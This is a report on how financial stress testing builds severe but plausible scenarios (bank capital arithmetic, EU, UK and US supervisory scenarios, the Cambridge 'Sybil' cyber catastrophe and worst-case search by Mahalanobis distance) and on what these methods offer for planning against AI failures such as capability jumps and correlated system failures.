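# Stress scenarios for risks with no precedent: what financial stress testing offers for planning against AI failures

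## What a stress scenario is, and three ways a risk can lack precedent

A stress test is a calculation of what a stated shock would do to an institution or a system. Banks run stress tests on their own loans and investments, insurers on the claims they may have to pay, and supervisors on whole banking systems. The shock comes from a scenario, which is a description in words, numbers or both of one possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one. In a typical bank scenario, a conflict pushes up energy prices, central banks raise interest rates, firms fail and people lose their jobs. The result is a figure for how much of its own money each bank would have left.

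Banks were already running stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but without much success. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, acknowledged in its 2009 *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* that those tests had not projected losses that were large compared with banks' capital or with what the crisis later cost them. Supervisors have since developed their own tests, which they typically run at least once a year.

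The Bank of England will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and interrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). People outside finance who plan for AI failures worry about, among other things, a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and many deployed systems failing together. Neither has left loss records that planners could use. Financial stress testers have long had to invent events and reason from them, so their methods are an obvious place to look for help.

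### One bank, from shock to capital ratio

Suppose a bank has lent £200 billion. Most of that money came from depositors, but £15 billion belongs to the shareholders and is a cushion that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators call the highest-quality part of the cushion Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1, and here all £15 billion qualifies. They compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each loan at a percentage of its face value, with lower percentages for safer loans. If this bank's loans count on average for half their value, its risk-weighted assets are £100 billion and its CET1 ratio is 15%.

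The testers begin with a baseline, a set of conditions close to the best available estimate of the future. In this baseline, the bank earns £3 billion over two years after running costs. Borrowers stop paying on 1% of the loans, or £2 billion, and the bank gets three quarters of that back by selling the houses and other property that secured the loans. It loses the other £0.5 billion, pays out the rest of its earnings in tax and dividends, and ends with as much capital as it started with.

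In the adverse scenario, unemployment doubles, house prices fall by 30% and share prices halve. These are risk factors, meaning variables whose movement causes losses. Each one affects the bank through a transmission channel, a chain of causes that the testers have to spell out. People who lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages, so 5% of the loans go bad instead of 1%. The houses behind those loans now sell for less, so the bank recovers only half of what it is owed. Defaults rise fivefold, but loan losses rise tenfold, to £5 billion, because the two risk factors compound. Falling share prices cost the bank another £1 billion through its trading.

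| | Baseline | Adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital at the start | £15bn | £15bn |
| Income after running costs | +£3bn | +£2bn |
| Loan losses | −£0.5bn | −£5bn |
| Trading losses | none | −£1bn |
| Tax and dividends | −£2.5bn | none |
| CET1 capital at the end | £15bn | £11bn |
| Risk-weighted assets at the end | £100bn | £110bn |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 15% | 10% |

Risk-weighted assets grow because the remaining borrowers are riskier, which lowers the ratio by another percentage point even though the bank has lost no more money. The supervisor compares the 10% with a hurdle rate, the lowest ratio it will accept after the shock. If the hurdle is 7%, this bank passes. If it had failed, the supervisor could have told it to build up more capital.

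Real tests use the same arithmetic with many more lines. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) sets out a scenario in which trade breaks up, energy prices jump, UK output falls by 5% and unemployment reaches 8.5%. Income after costs added 3.3 percentage points to the combined CET1 ratio of the seven large lenders in the test. Bad loans reduced it by 3.3 points, trading losses by 2.0 and growth in risk-weighted assets by 1.1, while the banks' emergency steps added 0.8. Together with some smaller items, these changes lowered the ratio from 14.5% to 11.0% within a year, against a minimum of 6.2%.

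The damage a scenario does depends heavily on the bank. The 2026 US test covered 32 banks and included a 39% fall in commercial property prices, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects that the 32 banks together would lose $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Synchrony, a credit card lender, would lose 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate of any bank in the test, but its ratio would fall only from 12.6% to 12.5% because its revenue would far exceed those losses. First Citizens would lose 8.6% of its loans, and its ratio would fall from 11.2% to 6.7%.

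### Forecasts, sensitivity tests and tabletop exercises

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, so events can prove it wrong. A stress scenario describes something that could happen, without claiming that it probably will. Late in 2025 the Bank of England expected UK unemployment to peak at 5% and ease to 4.7% by the end of 2028, and in the same document it reported how banks would fare with unemployment at 8.5%. These figures are consistent because the Bank offered the higher one as an example from the tail of the probability distribution, where rare, extreme outcomes lie.

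The distinction matters more for AI because the forecasts are so unsteady. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. It advises officials to prepare, as defence planners do, for plausible and consequential cases without first agreeing on the odds. (Language models drafted most of the text for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers revised and checked it.) This advice seems right, but it leaves open how to choose among the many plausible cases without relying on the odds.

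In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes one variable, or a very few, and holds everything else constant, usually without explaining why the variable changed. Bank of England staff used one to estimate that a fall in house prices 10 percentage points deeper than in the 2025 scenario would roughly double UK mortgage losses from £12.3 billion. Losses rise unevenly because most UK mortgages are for less than 70% of the home's value. Prices can fall a long way before the typical loan exceeds what the home would sell for, and after that each further fall adds to losses. A sensitivity test shows this kind of threshold clearly, but it is less useful for describing a crisis, because house prices seldom collapse while other conditions stay the same.

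A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials or managers play their roles in an unfolding fictional crisis. It tests people and procedures, whereas a bank stress test assesses a balance sheet. Participants may discover that two agencies each expected the other to act, but they will not get an estimate of losses unless someone has built a model to produce it. UK financial firms held a related exercise in October 2026, an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud computing provider. The authorities scheduled another for December, on how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once, Business Quarter reported.

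All three differ from the reverse stress test, in which testers specify a failure and then look for events that would cause it. The Basel Committee's current principles include reverse stress testing alongside sensitivity and scenario analysis.

### Three kinds of missing precedent

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* distinguishes historical scenarios, which replicate the shocks of one or more actual episodes, from hypothetical scenarios, which are any sets of shocks not meant to replicate such episodes. The hypothetical category is too broad for this report because it includes both a slightly deeper recession and an AI model that learns overnight to break into banks. This report therefore uses its own division, below, which sorts risks by what the records lack.

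In a record move, a familiar variable goes beyond the range of its past data, as the price of nickel did in 2022. Traders on the London Metal Exchange faced huge margin calls, which are demands for cash to cover losing positions, and the disruption forced a halt to trading.

The AI counterpart would be a record fall in AI-related share prices. By the Bank of England's count, AI companies made up 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, by late 2025. Current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). If AI shares lost 80% of their value while all others held steady, the index would fall by about 35%, well short of the 57% fall in the Bank of England's 2025 test of banks. Even an extreme AI crash would therefore keep the index within the range that supervisors examine.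 The effect through debt is less certain. Large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount, according to an estimate in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), so losses could reach lenders as well as shareholders. Still, analysts have long records of share prices and defaults. Their main worry is the one that the house-price test exposed, that a relationship measured in ordinary times may change in extreme conditions.

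In a new combination, each variable stays within a range seen before, but the variables move together in a way nobody has seen. For example, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), policymakers were particularly concerned that several weaknesses could give way at once, including stretched share prices, heavy borrowing by hedge funds in government bond markets, and private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). Private markets have never been through a broad recession at their present size, so there is no record of how they would behave alongside the rest.

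Many AI trading agents selling at once would also be a new combination. Heavy selling has happened many times, but not by large numbers of AI agents that may all react alike. The Bank of England is testing whether such "herding" could amplify a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Combinations of shocks are hard to assess because their probability depends on how the shocks are related. Suppose two shocks each strike in one year out of twenty. If they are independent, they strike together in one year out of 400, but if a common cause always sets off both, they strike together in one year out of twenty. If the shocks have never coincided, nobody can choose between these estimates from data.

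A risk can lack precedent because it causes harm through a new mechanism, one that no recorded variable captures. Suppose a global cloud provider goes down for a week and several banks cannot make payments. Short outages have happened, and firms keep logs of them. But the damage from a long one would come from missed wage payments and unsettled trades, and the usual variables of output, prices and interest rates would not have moved beforehand.

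The AI example is a model that abruptly gains a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in banks' software without help. In July 2026 the Bank of England judged that rapid progress in frontier AI had already significantly increased cyber risk to financial stability. Researchers measure what models can do, but the data series are short. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often reach their ceiling within two years of release. The larger gap is in data linking models' abilities to the harm banks suffer. The imaginary bank's analysts can estimate from past recessions how many more borrowers default when unemployment doubles, but they have no past episodes from which to estimate how many days of payments a bank loses when a model's hacking ability doubles.

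A risk can lack data even when its mechanism is familiar. The investment firm Archegos used borrowed money to make large bets on shares through several banks, and it collapsed in March 2021 when prices fell and it could not pay. Investors had failed this way before, but none of the banks could see the firm's total borrowing. Better reporting can fill that sort of gap. Bank of England staff now search trade data for the same pattern around AI companies, although their data include only trades with at least one UK party.

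### The pandemic as a hard case

The 2020 pandemic had elements of all three kinds. US unemployment reached nearly 15% that April, a record for the monthly series, which began in 1948. The pandemic also produced a new combination, because UK banks let borrowers pause their mortgage payments and lost income did not lead to defaults in the usual way. It was a new mechanism for ordinary bank models, which had no variable for infections or for governments closing shops. But historians knew about the 1918 influenza, and life insurers had long counted a pandemic among the shocks they should be able to survive.

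Whether an event is "without precedent" therefore depends on whose records are used. This makes the three-way division less suitable for labelling events permanently, but more useful in practice. A planner who fears that many AI systems will fail together should look at blackouts and faulty software updates before deciding that nothing comparable exists, because some mechanisms that seem new will turn out to be old ones from another field.

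Neither of the two AI failures considered here is mainly a record move. Many systems failing together is largely a new combination, and a sudden jump in capability is largely a new mechanism. Which of finance's methods still work for these two kinds of risk?

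## How a story about a shock becomes a set of numbers

Scenario designers had to decide that house prices would fall by 30% in the imaginary bank's adverse scenario, rather than by 15% or 50%. They make hundreds of such choices. They base some on data, meaning measurements of what has already happened. They base others on models, which are equations that link variables, usually in the way they have moved together before, and they use judgement for the rest. The mix matters a great deal for risks with no precedent, because both data and models come from the past.

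Designers choose a threat, write a narrative, set the paths of a few "anchor" variables directly and use a model to fill in the others. They also decide how long the scenario lasts and whether it is severe enough. The 2025 stress test of European Union banks is a good example because its published scenario is unusually detailed. The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the test. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, designs the adverse scenario with the European Central Bank (ECB).

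### From a list of worries to a story

In late November 2024 the ESRB's General Board reviewed the main risks it saw, including new trade barriers, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, overpriced American shares, government debt, cyberattacks and banks' dependence on a few outside suppliers. Less than seven weeks later it approved a finished scenario. The ESRB's *Macro-financial scenario for the 2025 EU-wide banking sector stress test* (2025) uses only some of these risks, and leaves out climate change and breakdowns in critical financial infrastructure such as clearing houses. The Board had plenty of data on debts, prices and trade, but it still had to use judgement to decide which risk should drive the test.

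In the designers' story, geopolitical tension worsens, and countries raise tariffs and retaliate. Energy prices rise and supply chains break, so manufacturers' costs rise while export orders shrink. Investors stop expecting lower interest rates, and share prices drop. Investment funds have to sell in a hurry, which pushes prices down further. Firms cut jobs, households spend less and property loses value. Banks with mounting losses then lend less, and the recession deepens.

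A narrative like this gives the cause and direction of every movement, but not its size. In the story, cyberattacks on banks become more frequent and disrupt their operations, but none of the variables the ESRB published measures attacks or lost days of service. Banks received paths for output, unemployment, inflation, property, shares, exchange rates and interest rates, so the scenario gave them no figure from which to estimate the damage from cyberattacks. People who write scenarios for AI failures will probably have the same problem, because many of the harms have no standard variable.

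### Anchors, and a model for everything else

The US Federal Reserve's scenarios include an example of an anchor. In the Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of its two latest sets of scenarios, unemployment rises by 5.9 percentage points in the 2025 scenario and by 5.5 points in the 2026 one. It starts from different levels but peaks at exactly 10% in both, so the designers evidently chose the peak, and the size of the increase followed from it.

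Some anchors are crude. In the ESRB's *Macro-financial scenario for the 2020 EU-wide banking sector stress test* (2020), house prices in the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Russia, India and Peru all fall by 6%, 10% and 4% in successive years. A model fitted to such different housing markets would be unlikely to produce the same three numbers for each, so the designers presumably set the numbers by hand. By 2025 each of these countries had its own house price path.

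If designers set every variable by hand, they could easily produce an impossible economy, with output collapsing while employment booms. Designers use a model to keep the variables consistent. The EU designers began with a baseline, taken mainly from the December 2024 projections of national central banks, and added shocks to trade, energy prices, confidence and financial conditions. The model estimates how these shocks affect the other variables, such as how far exports fall when foreign customers buy less and how many jobs are lost when output shrinks.

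| EU average | 2024 | Adverse 2025 | Adverse 2026 | Adverse 2027 | Baseline 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 0.9% | −2.3% | −4.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Unemployment | 5.8% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| Inflation | 2.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Long-term interest rates | 3.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Share prices compared with 2024 | – | −50% | −46% | −42% | unchanged |

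In the scenario, EU output is 6.3% lower in 2027 than in 2024. In the baseline it grows by about 4.6% over the same period, so the scenario leaves output 10.4% below the baseline. The ESRB attributes half of that gap to shocks from abroad, mainly higher commodity prices and lost trade. Uncertainty, weak confidence and financial strain account for most of the rest.

In the model, higher energy costs push prices up at first, and workers ask for higher wages. But weak demand cancels almost all of the wage effect, and by 2027 inflation is slightly lower than in the baseline.

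The severity of a scenario depends on what people expected as well as on what happens, as short-term interest rates show. The one-year euro swap rate, the fixed rate that one party pays another for a year in return for a floating rate, was 3.2% in 2024. For 2025, it is 3.3% in the adverse scenario but falls to 2.1% in the baseline. Investors had already paid for assets on the assumption that rates would fall, so the adverse scenario harms them by keeping rates about where they were.

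The EBA's "no policy change" assumption is a convention rather than a product of data or a model. Under it, governments and central banks take no action in the crisis beyond what they would have done in the baseline. This is unrealistic, as the pause on UK mortgage payments in 2020 showed, but it stops designers from assuming policies that would rescue the banks, and they don't have to predict political decisions.

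Some designers rely more on statistics and select whole scenarios from patterns in past data. The ECB (2020) considers such scenarios more statistically plausible than those based mostly on judgement, but concedes that they are limited for future risks that the data do not yet reflect. This limitation is the main obstacle to using the approach for unprecedented risks.

### How long, and how bad

The EU scenario runs for three years, and that length affects the result. Share prices are at their lowest in the first year and have begun to recover by the end, but unemployment is still rising when the scenario stops, and financial shocks take full effect only in the final year. A five-year test with the same story would probably show more bad loans, while a one-year test would include the crash in share prices but miss much of the later damage.

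To judge severity, the ESRB compares the 2025 scenario with its predecessors. The 6.3% fall in EU output is slightly deeper than the 6.0% in the 2023 test, and the fall in the typical country is also deeper than in the 2018, 2020 and 2021 tests. Measured by distance from the baseline, however, the 2021 scenario was harsher. The ESRB cautions that overall severity also depends on other variables, and it regards the 2025 and earlier scenarios as broadly comparable.

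These comparisons all set one invented recession against another. The Bank of England provides a firmer reference point. As the ECB observes, the Bank does not discuss severity explicitly, but it shows figures from the global financial crisis beside its scenario paths. Readers can then see that something similar has happened. However, they may come to judge the next crisis by the last one, which is little help if the next one works differently.

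The 64 banks in the test would lose €547 billion over the scenario's three years, according to Agence Europe's *EBA's 2025 stress test reveals a stronger banking sector than in 2023* (2025). The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025) concludes that the largest EU banks would withstand the shock.

### The same countries in other designers' hands

Ten weeks after the ESRB approved its scenario, the Bank of England published its own for 2025, which also centres on disrupted trade and higher energy prices. Its *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) includes a separate stress for misconduct costs, such as fines and compensation, which the designers had to add because these costs do not follow from a recession.

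EU banks lend abroad, so the ESRB also had to give paths for the United Kingdom and the United States. We can therefore compare how different teams treat the same country. The British figures in the right-hand column below come from Credit Strategy's *Bank of England launches latest bank capital stress test*, and the American property figures from RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

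| | EU scenario, 2025 | Home authority's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| UK output | −10.0% | −5% |
| UK unemployment at its peak | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| UK inflation at its peak | 4.6% | 10% |
| UK house prices | −26.7% | −28% |
| US output | −7.4% | −7.8% (2025), −4.6% (2026) |
| US unemployment at its peak | 10.0% | 10% (both years) |
| US house prices | −9.8% | about −30% (2026) |
| US commercial property | −39.3% | −39% (2026) |

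Some of the differences arise because the EU figures are annual averages and the others are mostly peaks or troughs, but averaging cannot explain the largest gaps. The Bank of England's designers started with much the same story about trade and energy but arrived at a recession half as deep and inflation twice as high, with the Bank's own interest rate reaching 8%. An EU bank with American mortgages would face a mild fall in house prices in one test and a severe one in the other.

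The Federal Reserve's own scenarios also differ. Unemployment reaches 10% in both, but output falls by 7.8% in the first and 4.6% in the second. Even fixing peak unemployment therefore leaves a good deal of room in the other variables. A narrative, however detailed, settles very little about the numbers, so these differences don't mean that one of the teams made a mistake.

### A disaster that nobody has recorded

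Bank supervisors can study earlier recessions, but insurers sometimes need a figure for an event with no loss record, because they must be able to pay if many customers claim at once. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, builds scenarios for insurers and other businesses. *Cyber Catastrophe* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes what might follow if someone silently corrupted a database program that most large companies use, a scenario it calls the Sybil Logic Bomb.

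The researchers chose the threat through a workshop with computer security experts in July 2013 and about nine months of reading and consultation. They charted candidate events by the number of companies affected and the loss to each company. A flaw in Microsoft Windows would reach a vast number of companies but, in their view, do little harm to each, because IT departments know how to respond. An attack like Stuxnet, the malicious code that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, would seriously harm a few victims, while slow corruption of data could seriously harm a great many.

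The scenario involves Sybil, a fictional company with about half the world market for its type of database. A disaffected employee alters the code for decimal arithmetic so that results are wrong by up to 10% in either direction, but only when an input matches the last three digits of the computer's serial number. The altered code goes out in a routine upgrade, which customers trust.

Payrolls and invoices stay correct, because bookkeepers would quickly notice errors in them. The mistakes accumulate in engineering designs, trading models and drug trials. When a customer complains, support staff repeat the calculation on a different machine and get the right answer. Replacing the server seems to fix the fault, so people blame the server's manufacturer. Meanwhile, the wrong figures spread into the backups.

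Sybil finds the cause after 15 months and repairs the program. By then nobody can tell which stored data are sound. Businesses and consumers stop trusting computer systems. Ruffle and colleagues call this loss of trust an "information malaise", and it drives the economic downturn.

Ruffle and colleagues pair each of their fictional company failures with a real incident. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Xerox machines altered numbers in the documents they scanned. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, a disgruntled employee hacked the sewage pumps and caused 47 spills over six months. The scenario is new because a single hidden cause produces failures like these in thousands of companies at once. Real cases can show what each failure looks like inside a company, but not what happens when so many coincide.

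### Where the $4.5 trillion came from

To estimate the loss, the Cambridge team began with 600 large companies that represent about a quarter of world output. They used marketing data from real database vendors to estimate what share of companies in each industry would have Sybil's software. They then scored each of 150 industries from 1 to 10 for how much its core work depends on such a database. Mining scored 1 because a mine can keep operating when its database fails, while pharmaceuticals scored 9 because corrupted trial data could put a harmful drug on sale.

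The team multiplied the two to get a risk score, then multiplied that score by each company's revenue to get its "revenue at risk". They added up these amounts for each country, divided the sum by the companies' total revenue, and compared the result with the average. They then included a similar score for public spending to get a factor for how hard the attack would hit each country relative to the others.

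They applied these factors to three shocks (to productivity, share prices and consumer spending) in a model of the world economy from the consultancy Oxford Economics. The model projected five years of output with and without the shocks, and the loss is the difference between the two projections.

| Variant | Size of the shocks | Time undetected | Output lost over five years | As a share of one year's world output |
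|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 15 months | $4.5 trillion | 8% |
| S2 | 1.5 | 15 months | $7.4 trillion | 13% |
| S3 | 1.75 | 15 months | $8.8 trillion | 15% |
| X1 | 1.75 | 24 months | $15 trillion | 26% |

On the same measure, Ruffle and colleagues put the loss from the 2007–2008 financial crisis at $20 trillion. The differences between the scenario's variants are more informative than any single total. Making the shocks 75% larger roughly doubles the loss, and also leaving the fault undetected for nine more months adds another $6.2 trillion. If the model is even roughly right about the effect of late detection, a company would gain a lot from finding such faults sooner, whatever the true size of the loss.

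The totals have a weak foundation. The country factors compare each country with the average, so they determine how countries share the damage, not its size. If every industry's score doubled, the factors would stay the same. The total depends on the depth of the three shocks, which the team presents as curves without deriving their depth from the company scores or from past events. The model therefore produces the $4.5 trillion largely from the team's judgement.

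Some of the model's results also look strange. UK share prices fall by 18% in the mildest variant and 36% in the harshest, yet UK credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, do not move in any of the four variants. A real crisis of that size would very likely affect companies' borrowing costs. Ruffle and colleagues acknowledge that they were pushing models of normal economic behaviour outside their "comfort zone".

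Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has worked with the same Cambridge centre. Their earlier scenario of a cyberattack on the US power grid was meant as a stress test of very unlikely but plausible events, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015). A later series of nine "systemic risk scenarios" includes a pandemic, a geopolitical conflict and economic stagnation. In its cyber scenario, sophisticated attacks strike several financial firms at once, and worldwide losses could reach $3.5 trillion, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. That is less than the loss in Sybil's mildest variant, but the two scenarios describe different attacks, so the figures are a poor guide to which threat is worse. Since no attack of this kind has happened, the Lloyd's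 figure must also rest on assumed losses.

### Where judgement takes over

The designers of the EU scenario use judgement to decide how large the first shocks to trade and energy should be. The ESRB publishes the resulting paths country by country, breaks down their causes and warns readers not to treat the scenario as a forecast of the most likely shocks. But it does not explain why the starting shocks should be this large, and it refers readers to a 2020 annex for its design method.

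The Bank of England used judgement most clearly when it chose a smaller recession with far more inflation. Readers can use the historical figures beside its paths to judge that choice, but the figures do not show why the Bank made it.

The Federal Reserve asked the public to comment on its 2026 scenarios before adopting them, a practice whose merits are disputed. Its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* has a section on how much discretion the designers should have. It received five comments, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described the final scenarios as substantially similar to its proposals.

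Ruffle and colleagues are franker than any of the supervisors. They describe their estimates as "steeped in uncertainty" and say that they "arbitrarily" tripled companies' probability of default when calculating investment losses. They are also candid about likelihood, at least in the body of their report. They wanted an event with a one-in-100 chance in any year, but records of cyberattacks covered too short a period to identify one. They therefore graded attacks on their own five-point scale and assumed that a grade 4 attack was about that likely.

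Their story does not fit that grade very well. On their scale, grade 4 is typically the work of a security agency or a major criminal organisation, while malicious insiders belong to grade 3. Sybil's saboteur is a lone employee. If one employee could do this much damage, the event might be considerably more likely than the label suggests.

The executive summary nevertheless gives a 99% probability that no cyber catastrophe of this severity will occur in the following year. That percentage is not used to calculate the loss, which would be $4.5 trillion at any probability. It indicates how extreme the scenario is, and the evidence for it is a scale the team devised for that purpose.

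## What "severe but plausible" means, and how to search for the worst case

Supervisors ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to matter and believable enough to act on. Severity is easier to assess, because designers can compare a scenario with past crises. For plausibility, they have relied mostly on judgement. Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran point out in the *Journal of Risk* that the Federal Reserve calls its scenarios plausible without offering a framework for measuring plausibility. Without a measure, managers can dismiss an alarming result as far-fetched, and designers can miss an equally plausible scenario that would do far more damage.

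*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) measures a scenario's plausibility by its distance from average conditions. It sets a limit on that distance and searches all scenarios within the limit for the largest loss.

### Plausibility as a distance

With a single risk factor, it is simple to measure how extreme a scenario is. If yearly output growth has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 2 percentage points, a year with growth 6 points below average is three standard deviations out.

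With several factors, the analyst also has to allow for how they move together. If share prices usually fall when output falls, a joint fall is less surprising than a recession with booming shares. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both spread and joint movement:

D(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r is the list of factor values in the scenario and μ is the list of their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each factor's spread and of how strongly each pair moves together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks moves that are normal for those factors and enlarges moves that go against the usual pattern. For two factors that move by a and b standard deviations and have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

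D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose share prices have a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.3 with output. If output falls by 4 points and shares by 40%, both relative to their averages, each has moved two standard deviations and the distance is 2.5. If output falls by 4 points while shares rise by 40%, the distance is 3.4. With a correlation of 0.9, the two distances would be 2.1 and 8.9, so the second scenario would be close to impossible.

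Earlier researchers defined the plausible region by probability, for example as the ellipse-shaped region that holds 95% of outcomes. The maximum loss then depends on how many factors the analyst uses to describe the portfolio. Breuer and colleagues give the example of two risk managers with the same bonds, one of whom describes interest rates with 150 factors and the other with 310. With more factors, the region has to be wider to hold 95% of outcomes, so the second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. A limit on distance avoids this, because adding irrelevant factors does not change the worst loss within it.

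However, a distance has no fixed meaning as a probability. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) applies a related measure to the EU stress tests. It runs from 0.5, for a scenario that needs no unusual shocks, towards 1, for one that needs extreme shocks. The 2020 scenario scores 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario close to 0.90. In a model with the same eight variables and twelve quarters, a score of 0.9 could come from a single shock of ten standard deviations, which sounds absurdly remote, or from the same total distance spread evenly over all 96 shocks, at only about one standard deviation each.

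### Searching within the limit

Once the analysts have chosen a limit k, they look for the scenario with the largest loss among those with D(r) ≤ k. A higher k allows worse but less plausible scenarios.

Suppose a bank loses £2 billion for each percentage point that output falls and £0.2 billion for each percentage point that share prices fall. Output and share prices have the standard deviations used above, and k is 3. A one-standard-deviation fall in either factor costs £4 billion (2 × 2, or 0.2 × 20). If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation of the total loss is √(4² + 4² + 2 × 0.3 × 4 × 4), or about £6.45 billion. Because the loss function is linear, the worst loss is k times that figure.

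| Correlation | Fall in output | Fall in share prices | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 points | 48% | £19.3bn |
| 0.9 | 5.8 points | 58% | £23.4bn |

A designer who thinks only of recessions might choose a 6-point fall in output, which also lies at a distance of 3. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected fall in shares would be 18%, and the bank would lose £15.6 billion. The search finds an equally plausible scenario in which the bank loses £3.7 billion more.

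The 18% comes from a rule for setting the factors that a designer does not deliberately stress. Real portfolios depend on hundreds of factors, and designers usually want to fix only a few. They could leave the others at their latest values, set them to their long-run averages, or set them to their conditional expected values, which are their averages given the factors already fixed. Breuer and colleagues prove that the conditional expected values keep the scenario as plausible as possible. In the example, leaving shares at their average while output falls by 6 points raises the distance from 3 to 3.1. With a correlation of 0.9, the distance would rise to 6.9, because shares would almost never stay at their average in such a recession.

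The proof requires the factors to follow an elliptical distribution, in which equally likely combinations of factors form ellipses around the average. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is one example.

### What a hand-picked recession missed

Breuer and colleagues tried the search on loans by an Austrian bank. Each portfolio had 100 loans of €10,000, in euros or Swiss francs, to borrowers with a yearly default probability of 2% (rated B+) or 0.1% (rated BBB+). The bank expected to earn about €16,000 on each portfolio. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in Austrian output, with the other factors set to the values expected given that fall. This scenario was at a distance of 5.42.

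| Portfolio | Expected profit when output falls 3% | Expected profit in the worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, B+ | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Franc loans, BBB+ | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euro loans, B+ | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euro loans, BBB+ | €15,811 | €15,626 |

The recession barely affects the franc loans. In the worst case the bank loses almost 10% of what it lent, more than the 8% it holds in capital against the loans. *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the study, describes that case. Austrian output is almost exactly at its average, but the euro drops to 1.23 francs, about a fifth below its expected level, and Swiss interest rates rise to 4.4%. The borrowers earn euros and owe francs, so their debts grow while their incomes stay the same.

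Most of the benefit came from looking at the right factor, the exchange rate, which a careful banker could have done without the search. In the 2008 version's test of a 20% fall in the euro, the riskier franc portfolio lost €53,337. The search found a scenario at the same distance in which it lost €68,023, by combining a slightly smaller fall in the euro with higher Swiss interest rates. The additional loss of about €15,000 came from a combination that is harder to guess.

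For the euro loans, the worst case is a milder recession with rising interest rates. In the data, rates tend to fall in recessions, which helps borrowers, so the hand-picked recession was less harmful than it would have been with rising rates. Even so, the worst case found by the search reduced expected profit by less than €1,000 more than the hand-picked recession did.

The choice of k can change which scenario is worst, as well as the size of the loss. For the safer franc loans, the worst case at k = 4 is a stronger euro, which slightly reduces the value of the bank's interest margin, and the bank still earns €13,859. At k = 5 the worst case is a much weaker euro, and the bank loses €68,164. An analyst who reported only the result for k = 4 would have concluded that these loans were safe. The mathematics does not determine whether 4 or 5 is the proper limit.

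The Basel Committee also wanted stress tests to suggest ways of reducing risk. For this, Breuer and colleagues calculate how much of the worst loss each factor would cause if it moved alone. For the riskier franc loans at k = 4, the exchange rate accounts for 65%, and output and interest rates for less than 1% in total. The remaining third arises only when the factors move together, because a weaker euro and higher Swiss rates multiply each other's effect on what borrowers owe. The bank could remove most of the exchange-rate risk by buying currency options, although they would work less well if interest rates also changed.

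### When nobody has a loss function

Bank supervisors often lack a formula that turns a scenario into a loss, because they test dozens of banks with different loans. *A severity function approach to scenario selection* (Mokinski, 2017), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, replaces the loss with a severity function, which is any rule that scores how harmful each scenario is. The test's designers can estimate the rule from past data or from trial runs of the stress test, or guess it, which Mokinski calls "guesstimation".

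The designers also choose a severity level, α. At α = 99%, only 1% of possible scenarios score higher than the chosen one. Among scenarios with exactly that score, the method picks the one with the highest probability density under a forecasting model. If the severity function is linear and the factors are normally distributed, the answer has the same form as in the worst-case search, with k equal to the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. In this special case, the distance k can therefore be converted into a probability. In the two-factor example with a correlation of 0.3, 99% corresponds to a k of 2.33 and a loss of £15.0 billion. The original k of 3 corresponds to 99.87%, so the chance of a loss above £19.3 billion is about one in 740.

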